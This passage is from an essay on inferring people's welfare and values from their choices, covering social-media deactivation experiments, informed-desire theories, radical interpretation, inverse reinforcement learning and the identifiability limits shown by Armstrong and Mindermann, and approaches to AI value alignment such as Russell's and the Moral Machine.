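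Elster suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. A woman who prefers the town because she has tried both town and country will still prefer it if she has to move to the country. If her preference is adaptive, it will reverse once she lives there.

Even when we can identify an adaptive preference, it may still be a good guide to a person's welfare. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted to what he can still do, and most of us would be glad for him. We would think differently about a wife who no longer wants to leave the house because her husband has never allowed it. Elster distinguishes adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, but this may not explain the difference between the two cases, since the runner may not have planned his change either. To explain why the wife's case is worse, we need a view about what people ought to be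 free to do.

### Paying people to leave social media

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues compared how much money people would accept to give up Facebook with how they felt without it. They recruited 2,743 American users and asked how much each would want to be paid to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61 percent who would accept less than $102 to deactivate.

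Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family, but they knew less about the news. Their subjective well-being, measured by questions on topics such as happiness and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile.

So people wanted a good deal of money to give up something that was making them, on average, slightly less happy. They may have misjudged how Facebook affected them. Or they may have cared about things other than how they felt, such as following the news, and been willing to be a little less happy for them. People who think welfare is happiness will say these choices were a poor guide to it, but those who think welfare is getting what you want can disagree without disputing the study's data.

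After the experiment, the people who had left Facebook used it nearly a quarter less than those who had stayed, and asked for less money to leave again. This looks like learning, and Mill would have trusted their judgment more because they had tried both ways of living. But it could also be adaptation, if people who go without something gradually stop wanting it.

The benefit is small, as it was in a larger study run before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left either platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. Staying away longer improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

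These experiments changed what one person did while most of their friends stayed online. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than a thousand American college students about leaving together. They first asked how much money each student would want to deactivate TikTok or Instagram on their own for four weeks. They then asked how much each would want if all the other participants at their university were being asked to leave too. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have every participant leave, themselves included.

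For the first question, the researchers told each student that they would draw a sum at random and offer it to her only if her answers implied that she would accept it. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since they might miss a worthwhile offer if they asked for more than they wanted. The researchers also said that the campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

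The average results come from a later account, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026):

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would want, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would want, if others were being asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Users would *pay*, for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and nonusers together would pay, for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

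Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok and Instagram users who wanted everyone off the platform why they stayed on it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 40 percent of these TikTok users and 76 percent of these Instagram users. Only 5 percent of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so they weren't just hostile to apps.

Other answers are less consistent. By the payment measure, 60 percent of TikTok users would be better off if everyone left, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The first question concerns a single campus for four weeks and the second concerns the whole world, but the difference in answers still makes it less certain how many users wish TikTok didn't exist.

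The study still refutes the common inference that a product must be good for the people who freely use it. A student can choose whether to be on TikTok while her friends are there, but she can't choose for nobody to be there, so her choice doesn't reveal how she ranks that option. Hume's two men in a boat would have been in a similar position if both had sat still, since neither would have had a reason to start rowing alone.

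The researchers discovered this by asking about another preference, so they still treat what people want as the measure of their welfare. They also add up different students' dollar amounts. If four students would each pay $5 to keep TikTok and a fifth would pay $25 to be rid of it, the total favours getting rid of it. To conclude that this would do more good than harm, we have to compare what a dollar is worth to different people, which Robbins said economists could not do. Even if it would do more good, we would need a further premise to conclude that the university ought to override the other four.

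### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare when a person's choices are inconsistent. On their criterion, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a man orders soup when he chooses his lunch a day ahead, pie when he chooses at noon, and never salad when either is on the menu. Then soup and pie are both better for him than salad, but neither is better than the other. The criterion also fails to rank the two baskets of fruit that the shopper bought on Monday and Tuesday at £9 each.

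If conflicts are common, the criterion will rank very few options. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right. Their choice to step out is not evidence that they want to be run over, so economists can discard it.

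This is cautious, but it depends on two value judgments. The first is that whatever a person consistently chooses is better for them. But the campaigner may always choose the cause at his own expense, and the wife may always choose to stay at home. The second is about which circumstances to ignore. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of ordering as irrelevant to whether soup or pie is better, but pie may be better for a man who has become hungry, in which case his two choices don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel say to ignore the circumstances that should make no difference to a planner choosing on his behalf, and we can't tell which those are from what he orders.

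Statistical work on inconsistent shoppers needs the same premise. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that standard methods usually fail to identify a best-fitting utility function, and proposes basing welfare comparisons on a "robust preference relation" derived from the data. Even a robust relation is evidence about welfare only if the shopper's preferences reflect their welfare.

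### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers have looked beyond actual choices to what people would want if they were better informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly thought about all the relevant facts, without anyone adding value judgments. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. For example, a smoker might stop wanting to smoke after repeatedly picturing the damage to her lungs.

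In 1986 Peter Railton, another American philosopher, asked instead what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want you to want in your actual position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. It helps that the informed Lonnie is advising rather than choosing for himself, because his own needs are different. He would have no use for a guidebook, for example, but might want the uninformed Lonnie to buy one.

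What an informed Lonnie would want is a question of psychology. The claim that this would be *good* for Lonnie is a bridge premise. Railton supports it partly by arguing that a person's good must be something he could come to care about. This is plausible, but it shows at most that a good life must appeal to a person when he is thinking clearly, not that everything that would then appeal to him is good for him.

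David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be the adviser this theory needs. To compare the lives Lonnie might lead, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she lives them one after another, her memories of the earlier ones will change what the later ones are like. A simple religious life, for instance, may feel different to someone who remembers being a film star. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will have to remember them all at the end, and Sobel sees no reason to trust the preferences of someone who has just recovered from repeated amnesia.

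Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how people respond to the facts depends on their personality. To appreciate every life open to her, a shy woman would need to be able to respond as a bold one would. Gaining that ability may change her so much that her original, shy self has no special reason to take the changed woman's advice.

A defender could require less than full information, since we can tell Lonnie about the milk without having lived every possible life. But then we have to decide which facts to give people and how vividly to present them. A man who thinks hard enough about what happens to food in the stomach may lose his appetite. We don't conclude that eating is bad for him, because we already think it is good for people. Brandt could say that these facts aren't relevant or that the disgust would wear off, but we would still want the man to eat if it didn't.

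More information may also not change adaptive preferences. The wife could learn everything about life outside the house and still feel no wish to go out. We could require an ideal adviser to have had a free upbringing, but then we would be assuming the value we hoped to learn from the adviser.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists who study inconsistent choices treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without it. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "purifying" preferences. They criticize it for assuming that each person has inside them a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, and that a shell of faulty psychology keeps this agent from getting what it wants. They don't think psychologists have found any such agent.

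Their main example is a cafeteria in which a customer tends to take whichever he sees first, cake or fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that even if he had perfect information, attention and self-control, correct reasoning would not require him to choose the same dessert wherever it stood on the counter. Perhaps he just feels more like eating cake when he sees it first, and knows this about himself. Then he has made no mistake to correct, and he has no underlying purified preference between the two.

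An economist might reply that a cake's position is a silly reason to choose it, which may be good advice but applies a standard for choosing well rather than reporting a discovery about the customer. The criticism has less force against corrections of fact. Lonnie wants to feel better but is wrong about what milk will do, and the visitor wants to cross the road alive but is wrong about where the cars are. We can correct them both by appealing to aims they already have, without assuming that all their preferences are consistent. The cafeteria customer is harder to correct because he may have no settled aim that favours either dessert.

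Sugden himself proposes to stop asking what people would want if they were rational, and to judge economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, even if they want cake one day and fruit the next. This avoids the inner agent, but it needs the premise that such opportunities are valuable, and Robbins had already warned that people may not regard freedom to choose as an ultimate good. It is also not obvious how the proposal would help the students who want TikTok off their campus. Each of them already has the opportunity to leave, but they lack the opportunity to live among people who have left, which they can get only if enough of the others give up TikTok too.

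## Inferring what an agent values from what it does (1973 to the present)

Economists who infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases usually assume she knows what she is buying. Without that assumption, we can infer much less from her purchases. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. People's actions depend on both their beliefs and their desires, so we can make almost any desire fit an action if we are free to choose the belief that goes with it.

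### The principle of charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson studied an extreme form of this problem. In a 1973 article he asked how we could interpret a speaker if we knew nothing about her language, culture or psychology. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that, because we can't begin with detailed knowledge of her beliefs, we have to work out what she believes and what her words mean at the same time. Davidson thought that to do this we must follow the principle of charity, which means assuming that she is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true.

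Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, applies the principle to desires as well as beliefs, as Davidson had already done. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Two of the principles he proposes matter most here:

- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, we should look for beliefs and desires that would make raising it the best thing to do.
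- Charity: we should interpret Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire".

Lewis expects Karl to share roughly our basic values, but not all the particular desires we have formed from them. He makes allowances for Karl's upbringing, since Karl may not have learned to like raw eel.

Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* explains why we need an assumption of this kind. We wouldn't say that a woman believes there is a gun in the drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets and that drawers open. If we found no such order in her attitudes, we would doubt that she had attitudes at all.

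Some psychologists have objected that people reason badly. In one experiment, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to check whether every vowel has an odd number on the other side. They should turn over the E and the 4, but many turn over the E and the 5. Ludwig replies that psychologists can identify this as a mistake only because they already assume that their subjects are largely reasonable and are responding to the task.

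The assumption that Karl is largely rational can be purely descriptive, even though Lewis's use of the word "ought" makes charity look like a normative premise. The assumption is that people's beliefs, desires and actions mostly fit a certain pattern. An interpreter can use this pattern without recommending it, as a spectator can use the rules of chess to work out what a player is trying to do. Lewis treats his principles as platitudes that partly define "belief" and "desire" and partly make a well-confirmed claim about human beings.

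The advice to interpret Karl as wanting what he ought to want is more doubtful. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, note that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person in three ways. Lewis foresaw the complaint that we would be relying on our own opinion of what Karl ought to want. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he answered. But we could go by what people usually want instead. A vegetarian who thinks nobody ought to want meat should still guess that Karl probably wants some, if she knows nothing else about him. So charity about desires is good advice if it means assuming that Karl probably resembles other people, which is a factual premise, but it will often mislead us if it means assuming that he wants what is good, which is a normative one.

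Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that we couldn't work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his choices even if he were perfectly rational. In the decision theory Lewis relied on, choices determine only the product of how likely someone thinks an outcome is and how much they want it. A product of 6 could come from a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 10, or from 0.3 and 20. Other theories separate the two, but they either require more consistency than real people have or rely on information about the person's mind that the interpreter doesn't yet have. Lewis had said that if anyone proved that two different interpretations fitted all his principles perfectly, this would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles, but he called this a credo and gave no proof.

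We can infer beliefs from choices if we already know what the agent wants. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and gets a score for curing the patient. A hidden condition determines which treatment works. If we vary the probability of that condition, we can infer how effective the agent thinks each treatment is from the point at which it switches. But an agent that wanted to keep the patient ill would switch at the same point in the opposite direction, so we have to know its aim before we can interpret the switch.

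### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. The reward function is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), but nobody knows exactly how to write one for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is meant to avoid this problem by inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour.

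Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists who estimate preferences from choices over time independently developed very similar mathematics. They also describe a study, which they believe is the largest published use of the method, that inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

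People don't always choose the best route, so researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions. The probability of an action *a* rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of the action, including the later rewards it leads to, and the sum covers every available action. $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and if $\beta$ is very large, the agent almost always chooses the best action.

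Suppose a driver can take a coast road worth 2 to her or an inland road worth 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the probability that she takes the coast road is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73 percent. If $\beta$ is 3, it is about 95 percent. An observer has to reason in the other direction. From seeing her take the coast road on 73 trips out of 100, he might infer that it is worth 1 more to her than the inland road, but only if he has already assumed that $\beta$ is 1:

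| Assumed $\beta$ | Value of coast road minus value of inland road | Chance of coast road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour of this kind depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the reward, so a driver who chooses more randomly looks the same as one with smaller rewards. This doesn't matter if we only want to know which road she prefers. In the last row, though, she prefers the inland road and is systematically bad at choosing it. Researchers normally exclude this case by assuming that $\beta$ is never negative.

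### Many planners, many rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational she is. They represent a person by a reward function $R$, which describes what she wants, and a planner $p$, which describes how she goes about getting it, including her biases. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives her action in every situation. They suppose the observer already knows the whole policy and so can predict everything she will do. The observer must then find the planner and reward function that produced it, which satisfy $p(R)=\pi$.

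Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function fits every possible policy. To see this, choose any reward function and pair it with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the rewards are. Take an agent that always picks A over B. At least three pairs fit:

| How the agent chooses | Reward for A | Reward for B | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: takes the larger reward | 1 | 0 | Picks A |
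| Anti-rationally: takes the smaller reward | 0 | 1 | Picks A |
| By fixed habit: takes A regardless | 0 | 0 | Picks A |

The agent wants A in the first row, wants B in the second and has no preference in the third. We can't decide between the pairs by giving the agent other choices, because we can extend each pair to fit whatever the agent does. For the rational pair, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational pair, we reverse both the rewards and the planner. For the habit pair, we add the new choices to the habit.

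This can be a serious problem for anyone who tries to help the agent. A helper who brings it A will be exactly wrong if it wants B, and choosing by coin toss only halves the expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument that this doesn't help runs roughly as follows:

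1. We can recover the behaviour from any pair that fits it with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. We can also turn the behaviour into each of the three kinds of pair in the table with a few short instructions.
3. So those pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
4. The pair we would consider correct for a human being also has to record how her choices depart from what she wants. This takes extra information, so the correct pair is probably more complicated.
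5. So a preference for simplicity favours the wrong pairs.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for any reasonable programming language, though a contrived language could represent the correct pair with just the symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for step 4 but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they are willing to pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of that difference. People's disagreement about which choices are mistakes also suggests that we can't easily extract this information from behaviour.

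Somebody may still find a short theory of human error, which would make step 4 false. But by step 3, the correct pair could be only slightly simpler than the wrong ones. Reversing its planner and changing the sign of every reward would also produce a rival pair of nearly the same length. So even then, we couldn't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

This seems to conflict with everyday life, where we often work out what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and calls. She may want his money and think the odds are in her favour. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds four tens. We could find out which by watching how she plays when she knows his hand. But this test assumes that Alice plays sensibly to get whatever she wants. If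 she wanted to lose but was systematically bad at losing, she would play just as she would if she wanted the money.

We might do better by looking at how Alice reaches her decision. Two programs could always make the same choice, even if one calculates the odds from the cards and the other studies Bob's manner. The theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it concerns only behaviour. But we would need to know what the parts of the program represent, or, if Alice is human, what the parts of her brain do.

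### From behaviour to wants, and from wants to what is good

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". This conflates the gap between how a person behaves and what they value with the gap between what they value and what they ought to value.

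When we infer what someone wants from what she does, we infer one fact from another, much as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms that several diseases could cause. The missing premise might be the psychological claim that people usually try to get what they want. But to infer what is good from what she wants, we need an evaluative premise, as we did for the man who buys cigarettes every day.

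Others have also conflated the two gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* describes a grant to the researcher Owain Evans for a project subtitled "Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". The project set out to infer people's preferences from choices that are not always rational. If it succeeded, we would know what people prefer, which is still an "is" rather than an "ought".

The word "normative" has some justification, however. To call a choice a mistake, we have to compare it with some standard of good reasoning. If the person had a definite aim, the standard only helps us find it. But if the person has no settled aim, like the cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert he sees first, we are partly saying how he ought to choose. It isn't clear how much human behaviour is like this. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't settle this, because it works equally well whether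 or not there is a fact about what the person really wants.

### Learning how people go wrong

One response is to learn people's biases from examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A program that wrongly attributed his behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he could enjoy rewriting it.

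Shah and colleagues tested several approaches on simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some gave in to temptations on the way, and half of them also chose with random noise. A neural network inferred the agents' rewards from their behaviour. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards:

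| How the program modelled the agents | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they always chose what was best | 67.0% |
| Assumed they were noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned their biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, starting from a rational model | 86.4% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

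The approach in the last row was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72 percent of the moves of an agent with no biases, and no other approach exceeded 64 percent. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect this, since a model can predict everything an agent does and still be wrong about what the agent wants.

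The more successful approaches either assumed that the agents were nearly rational or were given the agents' rewards for most of the examples. We often know what people want in a particular situation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions researchers who estimated a driver's skill by relying on the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable, which nobody learned just from recording how cars move.

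The same difficulty arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies them in games where the result of a move may depend on how a partner responds. An agent with unchanged preferences may value the same move differently if it plans differently or expects a different response.

### What remains unknown, and how errors spread

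*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem about how much of an agent's reward function can be recovered from its behaviour, assuming noisy rationality. An observer who knows how the world responds to the agent's actions and how the agent discounts later rewards can recover the reward function except for a potential. A potential assigns each situation a number, which is added to the agent's reward when it arrives and subtracted when it leaves.

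Suppose we give a driver 5 extra points whenever she enters a town and take away 5 whenever she leaves it. If she starts and finishes outside the town and doesn't discount later rewards, the points cancel on every route, so she drives just as before. We therefore can't tell from her driving whether her reward function includes those points. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we need to recover an agent's true preferences if we want to understand it, but not if we only want to imitate it. They add that observing the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

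An inaccurate model of human beings is harder to deal with. Skalse and Abate point out that most methods assume people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, although psychologists have found that both assumptions are often false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model is wrong, the calculation still yields a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the agent's own. So we may get no warning that we have inferred the wrong values.

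Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The first concerns actions that vary continuously, like turning a steering wheel. However closely the assumed model matches the person's real behaviour, the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible. But the proof relies on changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which is unlikely in practice.

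The encouraging theorem assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. This rules out, for instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the numbers that describe the true reward function, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $D$ for the average difference between the assumed model and real behaviour, and $c$ for a positive constant. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the expected error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, both in simulations and with real people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. They also found a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness assumption fails. And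 the theorem takes for granted that a perfect model would identify a single reward function, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it infer what a person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she values more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

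### People who are still finding out what they want

So far we have assumed that the observed person already knows what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning, such as a person who tries several kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. Suppose we know only that her choices improve until, on average, she does about as well as if she had always picked the best kind. We can then learn which kind is best for her, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find how much better it is than the others. If we know instead that she is noisily rational and that her estimates of what she likes become accurate, we can also learn the size of the differences, because she will still watch the occasional comedy, and how often she does so depends on how much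 she likes comedies.

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) suggest that people learn what they value by treating feelings of reward, such as pleasure and disgust, as evidence. In their example, a man eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. When someone tells him that they are healthy, he thinks better of them again, without any new feeling, because he already values health. Finally, he partly discounts his disgust as evidence about his values, because he realizes that any insect in his mouth would disgust him.

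This is a plausible description of how people change their minds about what they want, but it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". Wentworth and Lorell take a person's values to be a structure in his mind that he can be mistaken about. His feelings are therefore evidence for another psychological fact, that he values escamoles. Sayre-McCord reads Mill as making the stronger claim that desiring something is evidence that it is good.

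It is also unclear which feelings the man should discount. He discounts his disgust because he thinks it is built in. But if Sharon Street is right, natural selection also built in our concern for our children, and few parents would value their children less on learning this. Wentworth and Lorell rely on a distinction between a built-in aversion and a person's "actual values", so they would need to explain what makes a feeling express one and not the other.

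### Values inferred from other values

People also value many things without ever getting a chance to show it. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, feels the same way. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy.

De Font-Reaulx argues that a program could learn human values in a similar way. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a program using standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A better program would infer that she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome by adding the value it has in itself to the value it gains by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose having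 flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her, or nothing if she thinks she is already immune.

This could help programs predict what people would want in situations nobody has yet faced, including new kinds of catastrophe. But we would still need charity to interpret what people do, because a Miriam who wanted to catch flu and always chose the worst means to her ends would also get vaccinated. And not every want is connected to others in such an orderly way, since people sometimes want something without knowing why.

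De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. A program with an accurate model of this person could predict that they would stop wanting to smoke if they learned the truth. To determine whether it should help them smoke, the program would still need a premise about what is good, or about what people are entitled to decide for themselves.

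## Building AI systems on records of human behaviour (2018–2026)

Developers can easily overlook the need for a premise about what is good, because a program trained on records of what people do will act on those records whether or not anyone has stated one. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that some developers have overlooked it. They think researchers working on value alignment, the project of making AI systems act according to human values, have concentrated on the alignment and neglected the values.

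### Machines that copy people

Kim and colleagues call an approach "mimetic" if the machine imitates people's conduct, preferences or opinions. They call it "anchored" if designers tie the machine to values worth having for their own sake, such as honesty and fairness. Someone could build a machine that is always honest, with a few well-known exceptions, or one that is only as honest as the average person. Anyone who thinks the second machine acts rightly seems to be relying on an argument like this:

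1. Few people tell the truth.
2. So it is ethical not to tell the truth.

Step 2 doesn't follow, however rare truthful people are. The paper's main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from conversations with users. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down.

Kim and colleagues say that Tay shows what goes wrong when designers commit the naturalistic fallacy. But Tay was a badly designed machine that drew no conclusions about ethics, and Microsoft clearly didn't conclude that the insults were acceptable because people had sent them. Anyone who defended such a machine on the ground that people behave the same way would be committing the fallacy.

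A defender could make the argument valid by adding the bridge premise "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues object that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would do harm. They also argue that the premise is self-defeating, because even people don't want to have the values they observe in other people.

These objections are stronger against copying people's conduct than against adopting their values. A man who pads his expenses may believe that cheating is wrong and want his accountant to be honest. But the premise is still false without qualification if we take it to mean that machines ought to do what people *think* is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that whole societies have practised and condoned slavery.

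Designers can avoid training a machine on bad examples. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but Kim and colleagues say that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". Choosing better-behaved pedestrians is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the designers' opinion of how people ought to walk down a street. Kim and colleagues don't object to this, as long as the designers state and defend their principles.

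### Learning what people want

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers three ways to avoid writing moral principles into a machine. The machine could learn from a moral expert, infer what people value from large amounts of data, or evolve in a simulated society from which designers select the most moral agents. With each method, somebody still has to decide who the expert is, whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths, or what makes one agent more moral than another. Gabriel concludes that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because people could be mistaken in both what they do and what they believe.

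The best reply is that a machine can learn from people without imitating them. Stuart Russell, one of the two computer scientists who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, makes this reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. A machine that copied the official would take bribes too, but one that inferred his aims would learn that he wants his children to do well and could look for an honest way to help them.

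Russell proposes building machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would treat people's behaviour as evidence of what they prefer. It would also have a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, since someone who tries to do so probably knows something about their own preferences that the machine has not learned.

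This answers the objection about cheating. The machine would still need an assumption about how people's actions reflect their wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't get one from behaviour alone. It would also need the premise that machines ought to satisfy human preferences, and some preferences are cruel. Russell suggests that designers could reasonably give no weight to a person's wish for somebody else to suffer. Most of us would agree, but a machine couldn't learn to ignore such wishes just by observing what people want.

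Designers also have to decide how to combine different people's preferences. Suppose a household robot cooks one supper for five people. Three of them like curry best, then pasta, then salad. The other two like pasta best, then salad, then curry. If the robot goes by first choices, it will cook curry. If it uses a Borda count, which here gives 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, it will cook pasta:

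| | Three people | Two people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Curry** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Pasta** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Salad** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Even perfect information about everyone's preferences would not determine which rule the robot should use to combine them. Counting only first choices gives a majority their favourite dish, while the Borda count spares two people the dish they like least.

The Moral Machine, a website run by the MIT Media Lab, has asked people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid hurting someone, and has collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. Kim and colleagues discuss a proposal to combine answers like these with a Borda count, which gives each option points based on how people rank it. They say we can conclude that the winning option is right only if we assume that whichever option gets the most points is the right thing to do.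 They doubt this assumption, citing a Pennsylvania convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

The website's designers left race out of their scenarios, and they could argue that the results therefore can't reflect racial prejudice. Kim and colleagues reply that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice. That choice was surely right, but it means the results are neither a full record of people's preferences nor a set of preferences that someone has checked on ethical grounds.

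### Delphi: predicting moral verdicts

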